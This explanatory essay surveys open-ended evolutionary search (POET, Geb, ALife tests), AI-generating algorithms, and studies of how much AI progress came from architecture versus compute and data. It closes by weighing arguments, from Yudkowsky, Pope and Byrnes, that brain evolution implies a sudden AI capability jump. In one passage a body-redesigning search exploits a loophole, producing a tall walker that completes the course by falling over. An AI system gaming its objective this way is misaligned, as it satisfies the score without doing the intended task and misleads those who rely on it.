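The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues could only choose target courses that POET had already solved, and POET offers no way to request a particular course. The curriculum also received only as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its direct ancestors, while POET was training up to 20 networks at once. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. So the experiment shows that POET can solve courses where direct training gets stuck, but not that it needs less computation to solve a given task.

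POET's growth is also limited, because each kind of obstacle has a maximum size. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. The walkers' networks always had two hidden layers of 40 units, so their architecture did not grow with the tasks. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which introduced a successor, states that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity and optimisation.

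### Artificial worlds with no score at all

Researchers in artificial life go further and remove the score. In Tierra, from the early 1990s, small programs copy themselves and compete for the resources of a simulated computer. Some programs evolved into parasites that exploited others, and then immune programs evolved. But Tierra and similar worlds eventually produced little that was new. Avida, a later world of the same kind, can give programs extra processing time for performing logical operations that the researchers choose, which partly brings back a fixed goal.

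To measure whether such a world is still evolving, researchers count how long its components, such as genes, survive. A component gains one point of activity for each time step it exists, and its points no longer count once it disappears. A useless gene can survive by luck, so the researchers also run a "shadow" copy of the world. The shadow has a birth or death whenever the original does, but chance determines which organism reproduces or dies. A world passes the test if its accumulated activity keeps growing and significant new components keep appearing, both beyond what happens in the shadow. The fossil record passes, but for years no artificial world did.

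In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported that a simulated world called Geb was the first system to pass this test. Geb contains up to 400 organisms, each controlled by a neural network that grows from inherited rewriting rules. Evolution therefore designs the wiring, with no score beyond survival and reproduction. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, activity kept increasing and new growth rules kept spreading. Diversity levelled off, as Channon expected, because the program limits the number of organisms and the size of their networks.

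Three of the 20 runs failed. In two, the population almost died out, and in the third, it was taken over by organisms that did nothing but turn and try to kill. Channon attributes all three failures to the small population.

Channon also doubted the test itself. Suppose a world always contains 50 components and one of them survives forever. After t steps, that component alone adds t/50 to the average activity, so the average grows without limit even if everything else has stagnated. The median avoids this problem, and Geb's median activity, compared with the shadow's, appeared to have stopped growing. But Channon did not fully trust that result either, because the shadow population had drifted far from the real one. He revised the comparison in *Improving and still passing the ALife test* and again classified Geb's evolution as unbounded.

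The stricter version of the test, which regularly resets the shadow to match the world it is compared with, is hard to pass. de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied it to a simulated world where simple creatures eat one another and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. Total activity kept growing in 8 of 20 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. None of the runs passed the stricter test, because new genes with a clear advantage almost never appeared. The researchers judged the curves by eye. They suggest that the world might still pass if they counted species instead of genes, and note that no artificial world seems to have matched the open-endedness of life on Earth.

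Activity statistics also measure survival rather than ability, so a world could pass the test forever even if its organisms never became more intelligent. Geb's result is good evidence that evolved networks can keep changing in useful ways without a goal, but we can infer little from it about whether they would ever learn to reason.

### Five ingredients from biology

In *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, another chapter of their textbook, Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen (2025) propose five features of natural evolution that could help neuroevolution continue indefinitely.

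Weak selection is one way to keep the growth going. Engineers usually keep small populations and select strongly because they want a good answer quickly. In nature, populations are large and many mutations make no difference to survival, so variants with no immediate use can persist until conditions change. Copying this would take far more computation, but computers are now powerful enough to make it worth trying.

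Mass extinction could also keep the growth going. A population that has filled every niche tends to stagnate. If a disaster empties most of the niches, lineages whose offspring vary more will refill them faster, so they will be more likely to have survivors after the next disaster. Repeated extinctions could therefore favour evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation.

Lehman and Miikkulainen tested this idea in 2015 on a grid of 401 × 401 cells, each representing a niche. Each individual occupied one cell and had some probability that its offspring would move to another, and this probability could mutate. Extinctions occurred at random intervals, every 2,500 generations on average, and killed all but five individuals. After 15,000 generations, the population was about 50% more evolvable than one without extinctions.

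That result is almost built into the model, because the model defines evolvability as the probability of moving. A second experiment used two-legged walkers with networks evolved by NEAT, and defined a niche as the place a walker reached in 15 seconds. Each extinction left only five occupied niches, but the population recovered quickly and eventually filled more niches than a population without extinctions. This is better evidence, because the networks had to change their behaviour to reach a new niche. But selection already rewarded novelty, and walkers that reach more places do not necessarily walk better.

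The third ingredient is an encoding that becomes easier to evolve over time. Researchers tested one, modelled on how genes regulate each other, on a small board game similar to Othello. The networks played against others that were also evolving, so the standard kept rising. The encoding produced better players than NEAT, and mutations harmed their offspring less.

The chapter's fourth ingredient, an expressive encoding, allows a small genetic change to have a very large effect. Suppose a genome has two switches and produces a string of ones if both are on and a string of zeros otherwise. If one parent has only the first switch on and the other has only the second, both produce zeros. But if their offspring takes each switch from a randomly chosen parent, it has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% chance of producing all ones. With a direct encoding, crossing two strings of zeros can only give zeros.

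The last ingredient, major transitions, is the hardest to reproduce. In evolution's major transitions, such as the one from single cells to animals, individuals joined into larger units, took on specialised roles and lost the ability to reproduce alone. A comparable transition in neuroevolution might combine networks with simple skills into a larger network that evolves as a whole. In lecture slides with the same title as the chapter, Miikkulainen (2026) notes that no computer experiment has yet produced a major transition. Several of the other ingredients have worked in small, separate experiments, but it is unknown whether a system that combined them would keep growing.

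### Algorithms that generate AI

Clune proposes to automate everything that produces intelligence. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent dozens of building blocks, such as kinds of layer and forms of memory, and someone eventually has to fit them all together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead start from something simple and produce general AI by itself. It would rest on three pillars:

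- searching for architectures automatically
- learning the learning algorithms themselves
- generating the environments in which the agents learn.

Architecture search belongs to the first pillar, and evolved rules for rewiring a network during its lifetime belong mostly to the second. POET, which Clune helped develop, was an early attempt at the third. He considers this pillar the hardest and least studied, because nobody knows which environments would lead to general intelligence, or in what order an agent should encounter them.

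Clune has two main arguments. The first is that researchers in computer vision spent decades designing features by hand, but after 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. He expects the same to happen to the design of AI itself. The second is that natural evolution has already produced general intelligence from a simple algorithm, so the approach can work.

The second argument shows that the approach is possible, but not that it would work with a practical amount of computation. Clune acknowledges that evolution needed an unfathomable amount, and hopes researchers can find shortcuts. In 2019 he thought this path more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was very uncertain. The most general systems since then have combined the two. People largely designed their architectures, and the systems learned their abilities from vast amounts of human writing.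 Hughes and colleagues cite a later article in which Clune argues that AI will go further if it builds on such data.

### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues go further than Clune by claiming that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. A fixed dataset contains a limited amount to learn, and an observer who has learned it all will find nothing new in a model of that data. To go beyond human knowledge, a system therefore has to propose its own ideas, test them against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do. Hughes and colleagues accept that a rich enough dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance.

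The claim is convincing for a system meant to keep making discoveries. It is weaker for the opening section's standard of doing better than any individual person, because a system would need to be open-ended only until it reached that level.

Using people as the observers also creates a problem, because a superhuman system could fail the test for open-endedness by improving beyond what they can learn from. An average Go player can learn from a program that is somewhat stronger, but at some point its moves become too strange to follow. By the formal definition, the program then stops being open-ended for that player, although it may still be improving. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a reason to build systems that help people understand their discoveries, both for safety and because people could not otherwise use the results.

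### Who chooses the world and the judge?

A more practical objection is that people still set the limits by choosing POET's obstacles, AdA's tasks and the rules of Go, and each process can develop only as far as its environment allows. Clune replies that the algorithm should generate the environments and their rewards as well. Computer code can describe an enormous range of environments, and Hughes and colleagues also suggest using the internet, or simulators that a network has learned from video.

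But wider limits bring back the problem of the maze without outer walls, since most of the possible environments are useless. They also leave more loopholes. When researchers let a search redesign a walker's body without constraints, it produced an extremely tall walker that completed the course by falling over and landing near the exit. The search therefore needs a way to select which new things are worth pursuing.

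Several research groups have used language models for that job, because the models have learned a great deal about what people find interesting. OMNI (2023) used one to choose which tasks an agent should learn next, and OMNI-EPIC (2024) extended this to environments written as code. ASI-ARCH (2025), from the previous section, made a language model's rating part of each design's fitness.

A language model that judges which results are interesting narrows the search in a way that a distance formula can't. Random static always differs from earlier static, so the formula would keep counting it as new, but a language model can classify it as dull. However, the model's judgements are based on what people have already written, so it may reject a valuable idea that looks strange or reward one that merely sounds original. ASI-ARCH also measured how well each network performed, which gave it some protection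 against such mistakes.

Hughes and colleagues likewise want outside evidence to correct the system's ideas. With such evidence, a system can exceed human ability even in a world that people made. People invented the rules of Go, and AlphaGo surpassed every human player under those rules. But the rules limited the breadth of what it learned, since learning chemistry doesn't help an agent win at Go. A process that aims at general ability needs a world with many kinds of problems and a reliable way to check the answers to each. Such checks are much harder to build for open-ended questions than for games.

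## How much of AI's progress has come from new architectures?

By late 2026, AI had most clearly surpassed human experts in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof step by step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two worked on it for about six weeks. Alpöge chose which approaches to explore, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments and far outpaced him near the end. He does not yet understand all of the result.

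The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every deduction. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day. They used several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with an evolutionary search, has also beaten human results. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method and 49 by one that Volker Strassen published in 1969. As Dubach notes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution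 in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

Other systems do expert-level work much faster than experts do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysics results, which would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The model was weaker than the best closed models when it appeared in July 2026, but its design is public.

### What the published designs have in common

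Kimi K3 is a modified transformer. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. K3 replaces almost all of these blocks with a mixture of experts, a set of 896 smaller blocks from which a trained router picks 16 for each token. The model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. At two operations per weight, that is about 0.2 trillion FLOPs per token, compared with 5.6 trillion if it used every weight.

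In a mixture of experts, the network determines some of its own connections by routing different tokens to different experts. But people decide the number, size and placement of the experts.

K3 uses hybrid attention, with linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention in the other 24. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the most common share of full attention in 2026 is about a quarter. Each layer in K3 can also select which earlier layers to draw on, instead of adding them all up equally. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this brings a small, consistent improvement and raises training cost by about 4%. He describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of a 48-billion-weight model that Moonshot AI had released a year earlier.

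The table shows how recent models differ, using details from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. A sparse attention layer consults only selected earlier tokens, at most 2,048 in these models. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, like linear attention in general, keep a fixed-size memory.

| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | Layers that combine information from different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
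| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 linear attention, 24 sparse attention |
| Mistral's October 2026 model | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 72 sparse attention |
| Meta's October 2026 model | 816 billion | 42 billion | 46 attention to nearby tokens, 16 full attention |
| NVIDIA's October 2026 vision-language model | 120 billion | 12 billion | 40 Mamba-2, 8 full attention |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 48 Gated DeltaNet, 16 full attention |

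Most of these ideas are several years old. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces mixtures of experts in transformers back to GShard, a 2020 model with more than 600 billion weights. Some designs depart further from the original transformer. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs its 28 middle layers twice, so each pass through the model runs 106 layers of computation instead of 78.

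Human researchers designed the main components. Automated search has mostly contributed smaller improvements, such as making trained language models cheaper to run. Moonshot AI reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the low-level code that runs on GPUs. This makes a network faster but does not change its connections.

### What the makers of closed models report

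The designs of the strongest closed models, including Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, are not public. The 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon covers the training data and methods only in general terms, as Zvi describes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what developers report about whether an AI designed any of a model's connections.

Google DeepMind's reports suggest that AI contributes much more to writing code than to choosing the design. According to the company's account of Argon's development, summarised in the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the production code, but people remain central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong. An AI could still have proposed some part of the architecture under human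 direction.

The specific contributions Google has made public are also mostly about speed. Dubach reports that AlphaEvolve made one piece of Gemini's low-level code 23% faster, which shortened the model's training by 1%. Google DeepMind (2026) reports a larger gain at the payments company Klarna, where AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a large transformer and improved its quality. This gain could have come from better code, better settings or a change to the architecture.

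### Measuring progress in saved computation

Researchers usually measure an improved algorithm by the training computation it saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOPs, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this measure to estimate how much of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from better algorithms. They collected results for 231 language models and fitted a formula for the error:

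L = A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, t is the time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Without the two factors containing t, the error in the formula would fall only with larger networks and more text. Those factors represent algorithmic progress by giving each passing year the same effect as a larger network and more text.

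By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14. Between 2014 and 2023, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. Over the same period, the computation that developers used grew about a millionfold.

These gains multiply, so they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one. The millionfold gain from extra computation is six factors of ten and the 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms is about 4.3, so computation accounts for 6/10.3, or 58%, of the combined growth. A more detailed analysis by Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scale. They estimated the transformer's gain at about sevenfold, with a range from 3 to 46. A sevenfold gain is about a fifth of the algorithmic progress on the logarithmic scale.

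The formula has serious weaknesses. It assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, and it can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, acknowledges a criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows with scale

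Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Together, the changes, including the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, reduced it only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlapped.

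The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a fairly high error but 29 at a lower error, which takes more computation to reach. The transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's as computation increased.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose that an LSTM's error is proportional to C^(−a) and a transformer's to C^(−b), where C is the computation relative to a budget at which the two are equally good. A transformer can match an LSTM using C/f, where

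f = C^(1 − a/b)

If a is 0.06 and b is 0.08, f is C^0.25. The transformer's saving then grows from a factor of 10 when C is 10,000 to a factor of 100 when C is 100 million, without any further invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOPs:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
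|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

This gives the transformer a far larger role than Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate did. They had assumed that switching to a transformer reduces the error by the same proportion at every scale, so their estimate of its gain hardly changed with size, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOPs to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Their method counted most of the transformer's growing advantage as general progress over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary field that switches to transformers in 2018 and then only builds larger ones. The method would show algorithmic progress every year, even though the algorithm did not change after the switch.

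The apparent rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. As mixture-of-experts transformers grow, they seem to become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. But they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the annual improvement by that measure is zero.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the estimate extrapolates the trends across about five orders of magnitude in computation. A small error in either slope would change the result a lot. Even so, the experiments support the view that one architectural change produced most of the algorithmic gain they could explain.

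Combining the two studies gives a rough answer for the period up to 2023. If computation grew by a factor of a million and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 3,360, the transformer's factor of 352 is about 27% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But the transformer's contribution can't really be separated from that of computation, because it would have helped much less without larger training runs.

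### Computation and data since the transformer

More recent models show how far AI can progress without another change of that size. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They compared each model's training computation with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and allowed for its developer and release date. Computation explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Training computation for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field gave a 7.5-fold gain.

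Algorithms mattered more for small models. The computation that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. The study counts better training data as part of technical progress, so even these gains did not all come from architecture.

Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that measured the effects of newer data and newer training recipes separately. The researchers trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The recipes included changes to the training method as well as the architecture, so the architecture's share was even smaller.

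This experiment probably understates the value of architecture for large models. Careful selection of text helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. Many architectural changes help mainly by keeping very large training runs stable or fitting them into memory, and a small test doesn't measure those benefits. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also argues that data has mattered more than algorithms, but notes that large companies had begun to adopt bigger architectural changes than in 2022–2024.

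The cost of reproducing an old model gives a similar picture. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now match it for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests one possible breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient code) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual numbers are guesses, but they show how a large total can come from several modest gains.

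None of these studies fully covers the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times more computation in the initial training. This shift required a new way of training and using transformers rather than a new architecture, and it accounts for many of the gains since 2024.

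### The bitter lesson

In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods relying on human knowledge of a subject may win at first, but general methods that make good use of more computation eventually overtake them. He called this the "bitter lesson" of AI research, and his examples included chess, Go and image recognition. The Algorithmic Bridge applies the lesson to every advance from GPT-2 to GPT-6 and predicts that AI research will follow the same pattern, with AI systems eventually improving themselves without human help.

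People who want networks to design themselves can cite this lesson, because a hand-designed architecture is also a piece of human knowledge. Like Clune, they expect a general search to replace it eventually. But the lesson favours whatever makes the best use of computation, and so far that has usually meant enlarging a fairly simple human design.

In data from Mertens and colleagues, ten times more computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Instead of training 1,000 candidate networks in a search, a developer could train one network with 1,000 times the computation. If the trend held, this would raise a score of 50% to about 91%. The comparison somewhat understates the value of search, because a good design can improve every later model, while each large training run produces only one.

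A search also has to test many networks, so it usually tests small ones, and a design's advantages may appear only in larger ones. ASI-ARCH, for example, began with networks of 20 million weights, which is within the range of sizes that Gundlach and colleagues trained. In that range, the transformer's advantage was far below 352. Ho and colleagues note that an LSTM can even be more efficient than a transformer at small scales. A search limited to such networks might therefore have rejected the transformer.

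Another discovery as valuable as the transformer would change the balance between search and scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he would bet that such an architecture exists, and Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may depend on finding one. It would have to run efficiently on available chips, which Dubach considers the reason the transformer succeeded. People designed the transformer, and no published automated search has found an improvement of comparable size.

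## Does the evolution of the human brain point to a sudden jump?

No automated search has yet found anything as valuable as the transformer, but natural selection, a search without foresight, produced the human brain. Some researchers take this as evidence that machine intelligence could rise abruptly. The best-known version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

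Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor about six million years ago. The human brain is now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans have travelled to the Moon. Yudkowsky reasons that if blind natural selection could make that difference in so short a time, improving a brain's design can't become steeply harder around the human level. A system that deliberately redesigned itself might then pass through that level quickly.

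The mathematics of selection shows how little evolution could do in the time. Suppose a mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s in a population of N. It has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and if it does, this takes about

2 ln(N)/s generations

A mutation that gives a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years, to do so. In six million years, therefore, only about 270 such mutations could spread one after another. Many others could spread at the same time, but only if they did not depend on each other.

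Yudkowsky also considers the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19%, and more thinking were of little further use, natural selection should have favored a smaller brain, freeing energy for other uses. Instead, brains grew. He infers that better brain designs made additional brain tissue more valuable.

A third part of the argument is weaker. Yudkowsky expects that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species would have stayed close behind the leader. But some did, including Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours. The gap between humans and other living animals looks so wide partly because every species in between died out.

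The argument also covers the wrong range of ability. The path from chimpanzees to humans ends at about the median human level, which is where a rapid jump, as defined in the opening section, starts. The differences between people are more relevant. Yudkowsky points to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose output was far more than twice an average scientist's, although his brain was nowhere near twice the usual size. This suggests that small differences can still matter a great deal above the median, but it doesn't show how far the trend would continue beyond the best human.

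### A scaled-up primate brain

Because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, Yudkowsky believes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better algorithms. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found evidence for a simpler account. She and her colleagues dissolved brains into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009 they reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number their trend for other primates predicts for a brain that size.

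Adding neurons enlarges a primate brain less than it enlarges the brains of other mammals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger too, while a primate brain is only about 11 times as large. A rodent with the human total of 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms. Humans inherited a compact layout that evolved long before they did, and they have the most neurons of any primate.

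A chimpanzee has an estimated 28 billion neurons, and humans have only about three times as many. This makes the human brain look less like a breakthrough in design. But it also suggests that enlarging an existing design can be enough, which supporters of scaling find encouraging.

In artificial networks, an increase of that size brings steady progress. A network three times as large, trained on three times as much text, needs about nine times the computation. By the trend that Mertens and colleagues measured, that much more computation would raise a score of 50% to about 68%. This gain is useful but far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer.

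We can't determine from neuron counts how much the algorithms changed, because the counts don't show how neurons connect. They also don't track intelligence closely across species. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. According to a 2014 count, long-finned pilot whales have roughly twice as many neurons in the neocortex as humans.

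If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, we still have to explain how humans got so far ahead of other animals. A reader commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* raises this as a problem for people who think that brains are already close to the best possible design and that intelligence grows smoothly with computation. On that view, humans should not have been able to gain such a large lead.

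### How much of it was culture?

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans succeed mainly because they learn from each other, so that skills and knowledge build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent. In 1861, for example, the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't know how to prepare it safely and, despite their large brains, couldn't work out for themselves what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations.

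Henrich also draws on tests that compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but they were far ahead at learning from others. The comparison is limited because the children's brains were still growing and adult humans would have done much better on all the tasks.

The timing also fits a cultural explanation. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000. Nearly everything that makes human abilities look exceptional, including writing, science and spaceflight, came after the brain had stopped growing.

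A simple model shows how a small biological change could have such a large effect. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction p of everything it knows. The total settles at

K = 1/(1 − p)

The total is 2 units if p is 0.5, 10 if p is 0.9, and 100 if p is 0.99. Improving the transmission of knowledge from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies what the population knows by ten, although no individual has become better at discovering things. If p reaches 1, the total grows forever.

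Such a threshold can be crossed only once. Language models already learn from much of what people have written, so they have received much of this benefit, and the human leap would be a poor guide to their future. Yudkowsky considers this objection and accepts that humans crossed thresholds of this kind, but doubts that such a young species is already far beyond them. Unlike people, AI systems could share exact copies of what they have learned. He also asks why the printing press brought such large gains if speech and writing had already captured most of the benefit.

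That reply leaves room for further gains, but the evidence from human evolution would then support a jump from better sharing of knowledge rather than from a better design for a single brain. The main potential benefit of networks that design their own connections is a better design for the individual network.

### Evolution and learning as separate loops

In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses the cultural explanation to argue that human evolution is a bad model of AI training. Evolution is an outer loop that changes genes once per generation, while learning is an inner loop that changes the brain throughout life. A human generation lasts about 800 million seconds, so if the brain adjusts its connections even once a second, it makes hundreds of millions of changes for each round of selection.

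For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Evolution preserved only genetic changes, which accumulated slowly. Once people could reliably pass on knowledge, what they learned during their lifetimes also began to accumulate. Because learning is much faster than evolution, progress sped up enormously.

Pope sees no similar untapped gains in ordinary AI training. Gradient descent changes the network's weights directly, and developers can keep and copy the result. They do not train a billion networks, discard what each one learned and keep only the settings of the learning rule. A jump like the human one would be possible only if developers had been throwing away most of their systems' learning in that way.

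This is a strong objection to applying the human case to language models, but some self-designing networks have the structure Pope describes. In the experiments of Plantec and colleagues, evolution set the rules for rewiring, each network rewired itself during its lifetime, and its learned connections were lost when that lifetime ended. Letting networks inherit those connections could bring a sudden gain, but it would mostly help the method catch up with ordinary training, because engineers already know how to copy weights.

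Language models lose some of what they learn too. A model can work out how to do a task during a long session, then start the next session without that knowledge. If developers found a reliable way to retain it, progress might speed up. The gain would probably be smaller than what humans gained from culture, because the models already start with so much accumulated knowledge.

### Byrnes's simple learning algorithm

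In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025) expects a jump for a different reason. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in AI ability.) He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building the brain fit into a small genome. It must also be very general, because people with the same brain design as our ancestors on the savannah invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which those ancestors needed.

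Nobody understands this algorithm well enough to reproduce it. Byrnes concludes that a much better way of learning remains undiscovered, and that its discovery would have abrupt effects:

- **Computation:** Training a system to human level would take about one gaming GPU, and a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022.
- **Research:** Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years.
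- **Time:** The same step would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

The jump would not depend on AI systems improving themselves, although that could shorten it. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more.

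In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic replies that an inefficient version of the algorithm would come first, and that someone would run it on a huge computer cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Based on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the critic estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

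How quickly a 300-fold increase in computation could happen depends on how much the first human-level system needs. If it runs on one GPU, a company could rent 300 of them the same afternoon. If it already needs the largest cluster in the world, and the available computation grows fivefold each year, the increase takes about three and a half years. Byrnes's forecast therefore relies heavily on his estimate of the computation required, which he bases on his own views of how the brain works.

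Another reply is that natural selection keeps only changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that each helped on their own. Engineers should then see a series of improvements, not a single leap. But they may not rediscover the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually.

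Events since 2025 have weakened a different part of the case. Byrnes argued that language models learn mainly by imitating people, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, and he did not expect them to become autonomous researchers. He used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time despite large rewards for finding it. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof, described in the previous section, has since settled the hypothesis. Language models can evidently go beyond what people already know, at least where a computer can check the answer.

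The brain still learns from far less data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, which *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020; "TAI" stands for transformative AI) equates to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. A more efficient learning method exists, since people have one, but it doesn't follow that the method is simple, efficient to run on computer chips or likely to arrive all at once.

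### Would we notice if intelligence were hard to evolve?

All these arguments rely on the human brain, which proves that intelligence is physically possible but is weaker evidence that it is easy to find. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) discuss the problem. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, as would any civilisation, however lucky its planet was.

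Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were random members of the set of all observers. Our own existence is then no evidence about whether intelligence is easy to evolve. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence were easy to evolve, there would be vastly more observers like us, so this assumption favours the theory that it is easy by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

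Under the first assumption, other features of life on Earth can still help show how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning and tool use independently. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so the steps from there to a clever animal can't require extraordinary luck. But these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, and the origin of neurons might have required such luck.

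Timing provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. If they are completed at some point within 5.6 billion years, the chance that this happens in the first 4.5 billion, as it did on Earth, is

(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

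For one step this is 80%, but for seven it is only 22%. The model therefore makes a long series of hard steps unlikely.

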